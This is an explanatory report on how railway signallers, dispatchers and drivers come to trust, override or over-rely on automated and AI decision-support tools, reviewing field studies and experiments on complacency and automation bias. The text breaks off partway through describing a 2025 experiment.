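# Preparing rail staff to work with AI decision support: trust, training, resistance and over-reliance

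## Who makes decisions on a railway and what AI tools tell them

Decision support on a railway is software that warns staff of a problem, predicts what trains will do or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Some of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. Newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from past data, or mathematical optimisation, in which a program searches for the plan that minimises something, usually total delay. The benefit depends on both the software and its users, who have to follow good advice, reject bad advice and still be able to run trains when the tool fails.

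People still make most of these decisions from experience. *DISPLIB* (2025), a collection of test problems for dispatching software, describes groups of dispatchers who work out train movements by hand in central control rooms. It reports that no published algorithm could yet handle every relevant case well in the short time live traffic allows.

### One late train

*Artificial intelligence at DB*, from the German state railway Deutsche Bahn, describes an ordinary delay that four people have to deal with. A school class boards a suburban train slowly, so the train leaves late and reaches a single-track section at the same time as another train.

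The station manager sees the platform, the camera feeds and the departure boards, and has between a few seconds and a few minutes to act, for example by sending staff to the doors, holding back a crowd or correcting an announcement. The manager is responsible for people's safety on the platform and the information they get there, but has no say in which train goes first. Duties vary between countries, and many small stations have no staff at all.

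The driver sees the signals, the speed and the timetable, but usually not other trains, and often has only seconds to decide. Drivers are responsible for obeying signals and speed limits. RailSafe's *NSG 606 Responding to signals and signs* (2024), which sets out Australian operating rules, requires them to obey signals. Because trains need a long distance to stop, it also forbids signallers to make a signal more restrictive just in front of an approaching train, unless something is wrong on the network.

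A British signaller explains in Network Rail's *What's it like to be a signaller?* that lights on the signal box display come on and go out as a train passes over electrical circuits in the track. The signaller then sets routes, lowers level crossings, makes sure the crossings are clear and clears the signals, all before the train arrives, so typically with minutes to spare. The job includes deciding whether a section of track is safe at a given moment, according to Network Rail's *Signalling opportunities*, and the signaller is accountable for that decision.

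When two trains need the same single track, the dispatcher decides which enters first. In Germany, a signaller controls a compact area, while a dispatcher watches a corridor or a larger network and coordinates several signallers, usually by telephone (Zieger and Richta, 2025, *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*). The dispatcher is responsible for punctuality across that area. According to *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, emergencies require a decision within minutes, while ordinary adjustments allow anything from minutes to a few hours. Zieger and Richta consider a plan for the next 20 minutes often sufficient, because too much changes after that.

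Other railways divide these duties differently. *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management*, from AAR, the trade association of American freight railroads, describes dispatchers who manage hundreds of miles of track and also give maintenance crews permission to occupy it. A finding about "dispatchers" in one country may therefore concern a job with more direct safety duties than dispatchers have in another.

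### What a wrong decision costs

If the dispatcher sends the wrong train first, the result is usually a delay rather than a collision, because the signaller works through an interlocking. Network Rail's *Interlocking* (2016) defines this as equipment that ties signals to points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another, and prevents a signaller from accidentally setting conflicting routes. In old signal boxes, a metal frame physically blocks the levers, while later installations use electrical circuits or software. According to RailSafe, a route-setting machine checks for conflicting movements and sets the points and signals for the route. The second train waits at a red signal, and its delay may spread because a local change on a dense network can affect traffic far away.

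Standards for this equipment are very strict. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom, cites the Copenhagen Metro, whose interlocking falls under safety integrity level 4. At that level, each function must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 11,000 years of operation. According to the paper, the typical accuracy target for AI models is 80 to 99%. One figure counts failures per hour and the other correct answers per case, but the gap between them helps explain why the paper reports that railways apply AI only outside safety-critical functions.

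Interlocking cannot make a driver stop. In *Train passes two stop signals exposes nationwide rail safety issue*, New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC, examined a train that ran past two stop signals towards a section of track with another vehicle on it. TAIC judged it virtually certain that the European Train Control System, which brakes a train automatically, would have stopped it before the second signal. Such events rose on the national network from 1.2 per million kilometres in 2020 to 3.2 in 2025. Signalling can also fail dangerously, which is known as a "wrong-side" failure. Britain's rail regulator, ORR (2025), calls for a thorough investigation of every such failure and plans to monitor the risks of moving from older systems to automated traffic management.

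An interlocking also has no information about a person on the track, a fallen rock or an overheated axle bearing, which can seize and derail a train. A warning may be the only thing that prompts anyone to act on these hazards, and a missed one can be fatal. Deutsche Bahn's *Digitaler Befehl* (2024) explains that once German staff learn of a person on the line, the signals go to red and the driver and signaller have to speak to each other directly. Bad or confusing dispatching advice can also do harm when signalling is out of order and trains move on spoken permission, because less equipment is then guarding against mistakes.

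### What the tools produce

The simplest output is a prediction. Some German systems use a fixed rule that carries a delay forward unchanged, so that a train five minutes late now is predicted to be five minutes late at every later stop. Deutsche Bahn's *Reisendeninformation* (2026), a presentation dated 12 May, contrasts this rule with RIPA, a forecasting tool that uses machine learning and expert knowledge to recalculate every minute from timetable, operating and live data. Its forecasts will still be wrong fairly often. Deutscher Bundestag's *Kundenkommunikation über den DB Navigator* (2026), which contains the government's answer to members of parliament, gives a quality target of above 74% for delay forecasts on late Deutsche Bahn trains by December 2026. The answer does not explain what the percentage measures, but if it is the share of acceptable forecasts, the target could be met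 with up to a quarter of forecasts falling short.

Conflict warnings alert staff when two trains will need the same piece of track at the same time. The Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail and Delft University of Technology demonstrated a program that checks for such conflicts on 27 May 2026, at an event in Sweden held by the European research project FP1 MOTIONAL (*Real Time Intelligence*, 2026). The program calculates how long each train will block each section under several driving styles, looks for overlaps, and either adjusts the trains' target times or sends the conflict back for a new plan. It uses fixed calculations and has so far run only in a simulator. In New Zealand, KiwiRail began using a commercial system on the Wairarapa line on 3 May 2025, RAILTARGET reported. According to FACCI, the French-Australian chamber of commerce, that system predicts traffic problems and offers control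 staff solutions.

Recommended train orders are harder to compute, and the choice of method matters more. In 2025, the German infrastructure manager DB InfraGO was piloting an assistant that uses mathematical optimisation, with machine learning only to speed up the search. Zieger and Richta explain that it uses optimisation because fixed rules mostly settle conflicts between two trains at a time, and each solution can create another conflict. Machine learning may find good solutions, but nobody can easily explain them or prove that they are the best available, which is a problem for a company that must not favour one train operator over another. Optimisation treats the whole area at once and gives a limit on how far the plan can be from the best possible one, but its computing time grows quickly with the size of the area.

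*Automated and Cross-Border Rail Traffic Management*, from Europe's Rail, describes a prototype that uses reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that improves by trial and error. The prototype carries out its own solution unless the dispatcher intervenes within a set time, so it goes beyond decision support. Tests in real operation should begin in 2027.

Driving advice gives a driver a speed that avoids an unnecessary stop. At the same event in May 2026, the research institute RISE and the Swedish infrastructure manager Trafikverket presented a tool for single-track lines. Its deep-learning model, a neural network with many layers, estimates running times, and an optimiser then adjusts the plan that supplies drivers' target points. A traffic controller used it with live trains in southern Sweden. The developers report better traffic flow, but their poster gives no figures for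 it.

Cameras on platforms and along the line produce alerts about people and objects. On China's high-speed network, AI software combines video and radar to recognise intruders on the track. 安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, reported on 20 August that the system had 56,000 cameras and that staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026. The official who gave these figures did not say how many alarms were false or how many intrusions the system missed. The Alstom engineers stated that railways do not use AI where lives are at stake, for instance to detect obstacles. Given the Chinese system, their statement seems to hold for functions that must meet a safety integrity level, but less well for alerts that go to a person.

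Equipment fault warnings mostly go to maintenance staff. Deutsche Bahn photographs trains as they pass under camera bridges, and image-recognition software marks possible damage for an employee to examine. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite work from 2025 that uses neural networks to predict faults in track circuits and in the machines that move points. Trackside hot-bearing detectors have traditionally just triggered an alarm above a fixed temperature.

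### Grades of automation

With all of these tools, a driver still controls the train. Automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates and brakes the train itself, and the industry grades ATO systems by how much work they leave to staff.

| Grade | Driving and stopping | Doors and departure | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Automatic, under a driver's supervision | Driver | Driver |
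| GoA3 | Automatic, no driver | Attendant aboard | Attendant aboard |
| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic or from a control centre |

ORR cites London's Docklands Light Railway as a system that needs no driver. Its trains carry an attendant, so it counts as GoA3. The railway opened in 1987, which shows that a high grade of automation does not require machine learning.

Automating one job can add work to another. ProRail, the University of Twente and the Dutch operator NS ran a simulation of GoA2 with seven teams, each made up of a driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. FP1 MOTIONAL reports that workload was higher for both the traffic controllers and the network controllers, and attributes this to working processes that did not fit together and a traffic management system with little decision support.

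### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

*Trust* is a person's attitude that a tool will help in an uncertain situation. A dispatcher trusts the tool if they expect its recommended train order to be sound before they have checked it. *Reliance* is what the person does with the tool, whether they follow it, check it or leave it to run. A dispatcher can rely on a tool with little trust in it, for example by accepting a recommendation they doubt in the rush hour because there is no time to work out an alternative.

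Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the tool performs in the current situation. A dispatcher with calibrated trust accepts advice about routine delays quickly, but checks it by hand when the data does not yet include a recent track closure. Mussi and colleagues call the two kinds of mismatch undertrust and overtrust. Undertrust can lead to *disuse*, which means ignoring or switching off a tool that would have helped. For example, a signaller might mute a camera alert after a week of false alarms and then miss a real trespasser.

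*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. A GoA2 driver who stops watching the line because the train has braked correctly for months is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. *Automation bias* is an error in which a person follows a tool's wrong advice or misses a problem because the tool did not report it. For example, a maintenance worker might pass a damaged train because the image software marked nothing.

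### Why research on older automation is used, and where it may mislead

Much of the research on these problems concerns autopilots, alarms and other automation with fixed rules. It applies to AI tools because the person has much the same task of watching a system that is usually right and deciding, with limited time, when to step in. Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of the Swiss and German railways, draw on this research for AI tools. They point out that it covers any technology operators have to work with, AI or not, and has not yet produced a general recipe for design.

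The comparison is weakest where staff need to know how a tool fails. The rule that a five-minute delay stays at five minutes is crude, but an experienced dispatcher knows its faults. It overestimates delays where the timetable has slack and underestimates them before a bottleneck, and these errors don't change from year to year. RIPA's developers, by contrast, have added data sources and changed its models since 2024 and plan to continue, so staff may have to relearn its faults. Rule-based software gets updates too, but an engineer can normally list the rules that changed. Even an unchanged AI model can become less accurate when traffic or weather no longer resembles its training data, a problem known as data drift.

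Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe image alterations that a person may not notice but that lead a model to misread a signal. Ordinary software checks are of limited help, because measuring how much of the code the tests have run shows little about behaviour that a model learns from data. One common method of explaining a model's result gives each input a share of the credit, and it can misrepresent the model when the inputs are correlated.

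Still, the old and new tools overlap. A dispatcher can hardly foresee what an optimiser will recommend for dozens of trains at once, even though engineers write every constraint in it. The Swedish and German tools both combine optimisation with machine learning. The older findings probably apply best where they concern human attention and workload. They are less useful where they assume that staff can learn a tool's weaknesses once and rely on that knowledge for years.

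## How staff come to trust, override or ignore a tool

Whether a dispatcher follows a recommended train order depends partly on trust, but also on how well they expect to manage without the tool and how much time they have to think. The field studies from railways and air traffic control mostly concern tools without machine learning, as do the laboratory experiments behind most of the theory.

### How trust turns into reliance

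*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of the early research, places trust in the middle of a sequence. A person forms beliefs about a tool, for example that its forecasts are usually accurate. These beliefs produce an attitude of trust, which leads to an intention to use the tool. The intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. A dispatcher may trust an optimiser and still ignore it because entering the latest track closure would take longer than solving the conflict by hand.

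According to Lee and See, the beliefs behind trust draw on three kinds of information: what the tool has achieved so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it to do (purpose). Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. If a dispatcher trusts a tool only because it has been right for a month, the first bad recommendation removes the only reason to trust it. A dispatcher who also knows that the tool has no data on track closures can attribute the error to the missing data and keep using the tool when no tracks are closed.

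Whether people use a tool depends on both their trust in it and their confidence in doing the task themselves. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray studied operators in a simulated pasteurisation plant who could run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Operators tended to choose manual control when their confidence in their own ability exceeded their trust in the automation. Two signallers who trust a tool equally may therefore use it differently, because the more experienced one expects to do better by hand. This choice can also change within a shift. Participants in the plant simulations turned to unreliable automation during faults, when they could no longer cope manually.

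Lee and See add *resolution* and *specificity* to the idea of calibrated trust. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. A dispatcher's trust has poor resolution if they trust a forecast that is usually ten minutes out almost as much as one that is usually a minute out. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A dispatcher whose trust is highly specific might trust a tool's arrival forecasts but not its train orders, and trust the forecasts less during a snowstorm. Average trust scores can hide these differences, because someone who trusts every function moderately may score the same as someone who fully trusts only the reliable half.

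A different division concerns where trust comes from. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, summarise it under three headings:

- *Dispositional trust* comes from the person, including personality, background and attitudes to technology.
- *Situational trust* depends on the circumstances, such as workload and the difficulty of the task.
- *Learned trust* comes from the tool's behaviour, reliability and displays.

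A railway can influence learned trust through design and training, and situational trust through staffing and workload. It has less influence over people's general disposition to trust, and the evidence gives little reason to select staff for it. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which the people most inclined to trust automation lost the most trust when it failed. They infer that less trusting people may calibrate their trust better. Lee and See cite an experiment that suggests the opposite. In it, people who scored high on a scale of complacent attitudes detected 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. The two results may be compatible, because a sharp loss of trust after a failure could be a sensible adjustment.

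Researchers also disagree about the order in which trust develops. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that trust rested first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and then on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022), the same group called for more replications. Lee and See describe a field study in which industrial operators' trust developed in roughly the opposite order, from trial and error to understanding and then to faith. A railway therefore can't count on staff passing through known stages. Trust can even fall with experience, as it did in the Dutch simulation of GoA2.

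### British signallers and Automatic Route Setting

Balfe and colleagues tested these ideas on working signallers. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has operated on parts of the British network for several decades. It sets each train's route from the timetable and uses algorithms to decide which train goes first when trains run late. ARS goes further than decision support because it acts without waiting for approval, but signallers remain responsible for sending trains along the correct routes in the correct order.

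ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it from experience. If they expect a bad choice, they can set a route before ARS does, disable ARS on one stretch of track or turn it off completely. Earlier research by the same group found that signallers rarely turn it off completely, and mostly do so in extreme disruption. In the plant simulations, by contrast, people turned to automation when things went wrong. The difference is probably because ARS performs badly during disruption, so signallers' trust in it drops further than their confidence in themselves.

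The study covered 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. All were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. A researcher carried out 24 observations, each from 4.30 to 6 pm, and coded what the signaller was doing every five seconds, giving 1,080 codes per observation. In a check of the method, two observers agreed on 80% of codes. Afterwards, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale.

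| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |

In 90 minutes, one signaller spent about a minute intervening and another spent about 17 minutes. Quiet time meant anything unrelated to the current traffic, such as reading, making tea or chatting. It came in short stretches, and nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more.

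The three observations at each workstation took place at the same time of day with nearly the same trains, so Balfe and colleagues attribute the spread in intervention time mainly to differences between signallers. But the researcher observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, and the time that signaller spent intervening differed greatly between the two days, even though trains ran smoothly on both. Some of what looks like personal style may therefore be day-to-day variation.

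All the signallers agreed that ARS works well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it works well in disruption. Most considered it less competent than themselves, and their overall trust in it was neutral. If they had decided whether to use it only by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, they would probably have set most routes by hand, yet ARS was in use in all but one observation. Leaving it on saves work, and a signaller who can correct a single route in a few seconds doesn't have to either accept every route it sets or turn it off.

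To test whether trust was related to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues ranked the signallers at each workstation against one another. After leaving out repeat observations and two with significant disruption, they had 19 people in low, medium and high groups. They compared only the low and high groups, which for intervention meant comparing eight people with five.

Signallers who intervened often and those who intervened little differed on seven of the 19 statements. Those who intervened little agreed more that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also agreed more that they could rely on it, that it gives explicit information about its intentions, and that they would feel certain of it even in situations they had no reason to expect it to handle. They reported more overall trust. Those who intervened often agreed more that ARS is very unpredictable. Signallers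 with much quiet time and those with little differed on two other statements, one about understanding and one about faith. The amount of monitoring was not significantly linked to any answer.

The study compared 19 statements for each of three activities, which makes 57 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would be significant by chance even if trust had nothing to do with behaviour. The study found nine, more than chance would normally produce if the answers were independent. But someone who likes ARS will tend to agree with several favourable statements, so a single chance difference between two small groups could appear in many of the tests. None of the nine would pass a strict correction for 57 tests.

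Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more in real control rooms than reliability or competence, the main influences in laboratory experiments. Their data support the claim that understanding matters better than the claim that it matters more than reliability or competence. When every signaller agrees that ARS works well in normal running, that belief cannot explain why some intervene more than others, but it may be why nearly all of them leave ARS on. The result about explicit information is odd, because ARS does not announce its next route. Perhaps signallers who can predict the route feel informed.

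The study does not show which signallers used ARS better. Balfe and colleagues count interventions as disuse, but the researcher recorded only that a signaller intervened, not whether this saved or lost time. A signaller who intervened often may have been correcting real mistakes.

### Chinese subway dispatchers

A larger survey came to a different conclusion about understanding. *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (2025) concerns the system (ATS) that Chinese subway dispatchers use to monitor trains and respond to emergencies. In five cities, 214 experienced dispatchers, averaging 13.3 years' service, filled in a questionnaire. The researchers discarded questionnaires that had contradictory answers or were completed unusually quickly or slowly, which left 160.

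Dispatchers rated 18 statements from 1 to 7, three for each of six concepts: their knowledge of the system, the transparency of its interface, its backup capability, their trust in it, their reliance on it in routine work, and their reliance on it in emergencies. The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which starts from a diagram of proposed links between concepts and estimates how strongly each concept predicts the next, taking the other links into account.

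Transparency and backup capability both predicted trust. Knowledge did not predict it directly. Its standardised coefficient was 0.09, where 0 means no link, and chance could easily produce a result of that size. However, dispatchers who reported more knowledge rated the interface as more transparent, so knowledge may have contributed to trust indirectly.

Dispatchers who trusted ATS more relied on it more in routine monitoring, but trust did not predict reliance in emergencies (coefficient −0.05). Those who relied on ATS more in routine work also relied on it more in emergencies. The indirect effect of trust on emergency reliance, through routine reliance, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064). The researchers suggest that dispatchers in an emergency give the situation more weight than their general trust in the system. In interviews, dispatchers described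 confirming the same information through several channels because relying on ATS alone is often impractical.

The wording of the statements changes what some of these results mean. Only one of the three statements on backup capability mentions backups, and the researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly with the others. The other two cover whether ATS has ever had a crash that affected operations and whether it detects anomalies quickly and accurately. The factor that predicted trust was therefore closer to reliability and competence, which agrees with the laboratory research. The statements on transparency cover a user-friendly interface and timely, well-sorted information, but not why the system does something or what it will do next.

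The trust score has a similar weakness. One of its three statements expresses confidence in ATS. The other two lower dispatchers' scores for checking its information through other channels, which is a behaviour, and for preferring their own judgement when they disagree with it, which is closer to self-confidence. A dispatcher who phones a station to confirm a doubtful reading therefore counts as less trusting, even though their trust may be well calibrated.

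### Why the two studies disagree

The survey paper points to its larger sample and to the difference between observing behaviour and asking about knowledge accumulated over a long time. It also suggests that dispatching is so complex that greater knowledge may not bring greater trust. A simpler explanation is that the two studies measured different relationships. The British study found that understanding went with fewer interventions, while the Chinese study tested whether knowledge predicted reported trust after accounting for transparency and reliability.

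"Knowledge" also meant different things in the British and Chinese studies. One statement that separated British signallers was whether they understood why ARS makes its decisions. Chinese dispatchers rated their knowledge of hardware and software, their ability to understand the interface, and whether its terms matched the operating rules. A person can know the equipment well and still be unable to predict what it will do next. Because one of the dispatchers' knowledge statements is partly about the interface, an effect of knowledge could easily appear in the model as an effect of transparency.

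Supervision may also have affected the answers. The Chinese dispatchers filled in the questionnaire under the supervision of duty managers or more senior staff, which would make it awkward to admit to knowing little about the system. If most of them rated their knowledge highly for this reason, the scores would hardly vary and could not predict much. Self-report can also create correlations between ratings, because someone who is generally satisfied with ATS may give it high marks for its interface, reliability and usefulness alike. Observing behaviour avoids that problem, but a researcher who sees a signaller set a route by hand cannot tell whether the reason was distrust, habit or a phone call ten minutes earlier.

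Culture is another possible factor, although neither study tested it. Lee and See cite a survey in which Americans trusted people in general more than Japanese respondents did, and they advise checking findings about automation from one culture before applying them in another.

Neither study can show what causes what, because both measured trust only once. Understanding ARS may lead signallers to intervene less, or intervening less may help them understand it, because they see more of its decisions. A quiet workstation or a good instructor could also produce both better understanding and fewer interventions. To distinguish between these explanations, a railway could give randomly chosen signallers extra instruction and compare how often they and their colleagues intervene before and after. Until someone does this, railways can reasonably explain a tool's decisions to staff, but not promise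 that doing so will reduce overrides. Balfe and colleagues observed no real emergency, so their study cannot confirm or contradict the Chinese result for emergencies.

### Drivers and speed advice

Driver advisory systems show advice on a screen in the cab, such as a target speed, a suggestion to cut power and coast, or how early or late the train is. *Fahr umweltbewusst!* (2018), published by the German rail promotion association Allianz pro Schiene, stresses that the driver decides whether to accept the advice. The association estimated that well under half of train runs in Germany used such systems at the time, so many drivers received no advice.

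Reliable figures for how often drivers follow speed advice are hard to find. An operator can log that an app was open, but showing that a driver slowed down because of it is much harder. Some of the closest evidence comes from the Dutch operator NS, whose drivers have a tablet showing coasting advice, the timetable, temporary speed restrictions and the sections of track occupied by trains ahead. According to *Analysis of energy-efficient train driving applications in real-world operations*, train movement data still show differences in how much drivers apply energy-efficient driving. Some drivers may be ignoring the advice, while others may have left late and had no time to coast.

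*Quantifying the operational benefits of a railway Driver Advisory System* (Michels, 2025) compared Dutch freight trains with and without an app called RouteLint. ProRail developed the app, which shows drivers their timekeeping, the route ahead and the positions of nearby trains. It gives no speed advice, because in the Netherlands that would count as directing train operations, which is the train companies' job. The data cover 23,573 trains between Eindhoven and Tilburg from August 2024 to July 2025.

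Trains with RouteLint ran closer to the timetable, typically by 10 to 30 seconds around the main stations and by 66 seconds at the best location. They met about 6% fewer unplanned yellow signals, which tell a driver to slow down and prepare to stop. But when a passenger train merged onto the line ahead, they met 31% more. Michels attributes this to the app's lack of information about conflicts with merging trains. A driver who keeps to the timetable may then arrive at the junction just as the passenger train is crossing it.

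These results are limited because the logs record which trains used RouteLint but not what their drivers did with it. Companies and drivers also weren't assigned the app at random, so those that chose it may have been more punctual anyway. If drivers did follow the advice, the figures for merging trains illustrate why trust needs to be specific to the situation. The right response would be to use the app on open line and discount it before certain junctions, but measuring average compliance would count that discounting as a failure to follow advice.

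Drivers have a clear reason to ignore a system when its advice is out of date. Traditional driver advisory systems use a fixed schedule and cannot account for delays, congestion at junctions or temporary restrictions, according to Global Railway Review's *Real-time Connected Driver Advisory Systems to enhance European railway operations*. *Connected Driver Advisory System*, a trade article, explains that standalone systems stop working when a train is far off its timetable. If a signaller sends the train onto a slower line than planned, the driver may switch the advice off because it no longer fits. Connected systems receive updates from traffic control, which should reduce this problem. Sweden has tested them since 2011, according to Europe's Rail (2025).

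Unclear priorities are another reason staff disregard a tool's advice. A timetable usually contains some spare running time, which a driver can use for coasting or keep in reserve against delay. Studer's *Pilotversuch Energiesparende Fahrweise* reports that the Swiss railway BLS had no clear rule on when and how far to use this time to save energy. Drivers each developed their own strategy, so driving styles varied widely, and they also lacked information they needed to drive efficiently. Under these conditions, a driver who disregards a coasting suggestion may trust the calculation but prefer to arrive early. A company that mistook this for distrust would try to build trust in the tool instead of clarifying its priorities.

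### How people judge an AI's mistakes

Staff learn about a tool partly from its errors, and they do not weigh all errors equally. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments on this at TUD Dresden University of Technology, each with 33 participants from the general public. Participants watched 48 sequences of ten railway images in which red patches marked the people an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the patches by hand to control the mistakes. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings in writing.

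In the first experiment, perfect detection received an average rating of 95 points. When the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see, the rating fell to 66, and when it missed people in plain sight, to 54. So most of the penalty was for missing someone at all. Ratings were higher if the AI missed a person in only two of the ten images, but missing them in three was about as bad as missing them in all ten.

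The missed person's position had the largest effect on ratings. Among the harder-to-see cases, ratings averaged 36 when the person was on the track close to the train and 82 when the person was far away and clear of the track. An instruction video had explained that the AI could only detect people and could not judge danger, but participants still rated it lower for dangerous misses, as if it were meant to prevent collisions.

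The second experiment introduced false alarms, such as a safety vest marked as a person. False alarms scored 79 points on average and misses 65. Much of the gap came from a difference in danger, because almost none of the false alarms were on the track. For objects and people outside the train's path, misses scored lower than false alarms only when the object or person was close to the train. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating by about 6 points, whereas a false alarm alone had lowered it by about 16 in the second. A false alarm seems to matter less when the tool has also made a more serious mistake.

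Participants also rated a whole sequence lower than the average of their ratings for its ten images. The difference was 15 points for sequences in which people were missed in plain sight. If railway staff react the same way, one memorable miss could outweigh many correct detections in their overall opinion of a camera system.

That is still uncertain, because the participants were not railway staff, were not running trains and rated the system's performance without having to decide whether to rely on it. Müller expects that railway experts might pay even more attention to danger, while AI experts might keep more closely to what the system can do. A driver or signaller may reasonably judge by danger, because they have to care about the consequences. But such ratings are a problem when people use them to check whether a detector meets its specification, since the same technical error can look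 acceptable or disastrous depending on where someone was standing.

### Colleagues and institutions

Control room staff form their opinions of a tool partly through other people. Lee and See note that reputation and gossip affect people's trust in a person or system they have had no direct contact with. The clearest evidence of how this works with tools comes from air traffic control. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and held discussions with 12 of them, along with instructors at a training college. The controllers' existing tools predict when aircraft may come too close to each other. AI agents for this work were still under development, so the study describes the conditions in which they would be used, not how controllers respond to them.

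One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were never real, and that users had to become "good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another considered a tool right about 90% of the time and had learned where to be careful after being caught out by its errors. Both figures are impressions rather than measured error rates. Procter and Rouncefield use the term *trust contours* for knowledge of where a tool is dependable and where it is not, a concept close to Lee and See's specificity.

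Controllers learn much of this from one another. They work in groups called watches, whose members share shifts, see how colleagues use the tools and exchange tips. Watches differ somewhat in how they use the same equipment. A new controller may therefore pick up a sensible warning about a tool's weak point, or an old prejudice, before using the tool.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers' trust in tools, colleagues and institutions is connected. A controller may use shortcuts and leave some arrangements unspoken with an experienced, familiar colleague, but works more formally and makes intentions explicit with someone newly qualified. Controllers can work together at all because they trust the institution, and each knows what training and assessment the other has passed. They are trained never to rely solely on a tool for a decision,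 so they compare it with other tools, draw on what they know about how it works and remember cases in which colleagues have found it wrong.

A controller can therefore work safely with a tool that is often wrong, as long as the group knows when it is wrong. A new tool starts at a disadvantage because nobody has yet learned its weak points. If an update to a machine-learning tool changes those weak points, a tip that was good last year can mislead the whole watch.

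Railway control rooms probably have similar local habits, but the evidence is thin. Balfe and colleagues compared a signalling centre that had a reputation for low use of ARS with one that had a reputation for high use. At one pair of comparable workstations, signallers in the low-use centre spent 9% of their time intervening, against 4% in the high-use centre. At the other pair, the figures were 12% and 13%. Three observations per workstation are too few to show whether the centres had different cultures.

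## How reliable tools lead to complacency and over-reliance

British signallers monitor Automatic Route Setting partly because they have seen it make poor choices. A tool that is nearly always right gives staff less reason to check it. Suppose a dispatcher checks every recommended train order by hand, taking time from phone calls and other conflicts, and finds nothing wrong several hundred times in a row. The dispatcher will probably start to check less often or less carefully, without deciding to. When the tool then recommends something harmful, the dispatcher finds the error late or not at all.

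People become complacent about reliable tools partly because they trust them and partly because other tasks compete for their attention. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, review research in which people with both manual and automated tasks tend to favour the manual ones. This is understandable, because only the automated tasks carry on without them. A person who is busy with other work may therefore neglect a tool even if they don't especially trust it.

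Merritt and colleagues also asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations with a high workload. The answers correlated with people's attitudes to monitoring (0.42 in magnitude, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but not significantly with their attitudes to using automation to ease their workload. What people say they would do is a weak guide to what staff do in a control room at rush hour. Still, a railway may learn more by asking staff whether they think checking is worth the time than by asking whether they like automation.

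Automation bias takes two forms. Staff make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the tool did not report it, and an *error of commission* when they follow its wrong advice. A dispatcher can catch wrong advice by comparing it with other information when it appears, but a missing warning is harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

### The early experiments

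Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. Participants in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while an automated system checked for faults. The system sometimes failed, and participants had to deal with the fault themselves. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others.

According to Merritt and colleagues, complacency was greatest when reliability was high and constant, but reliability made no difference to complacency when participants only had to monitor the system. Variable reliability may have kept people alert because they saw the system fail more often at some times than at others. The monitoring-only result suggests that a railway could easily underestimate complacency if it tested a tool with dispatchers who had no calls to answer or other trains to manage.

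Merritt and colleagues cite later eye-tracking studies in which participants who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen where the failures appeared. Two other research groups moved the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate complacency. People can evidently look at a display without taking in what it shows. In another experiment, participants detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

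These experiments mostly concern omission. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick examined both kinds of error in a simulated flight task, with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to report, and did worse at monitoring than people without it. Some also followed its wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

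The participants were students, whose mistakes could not harm passengers or their own careers, and laboratory tools fail far more often than a railway would accept. The experiments are therefore better evidence that these errors occur than of how often they would occur in a control room.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. More practice with a tool that works well mostly gives people more evidence that it works well. This conclusion does not rule out that training could help if instructors deliberately make the tool fail.

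### Newer evidence on wrong advice

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 university students to decide whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. In two of three sessions, a cartoon figure above the shape suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%, no better than chance. In the third, students worked without suggestions. Each session had 400 trials, and students learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly.

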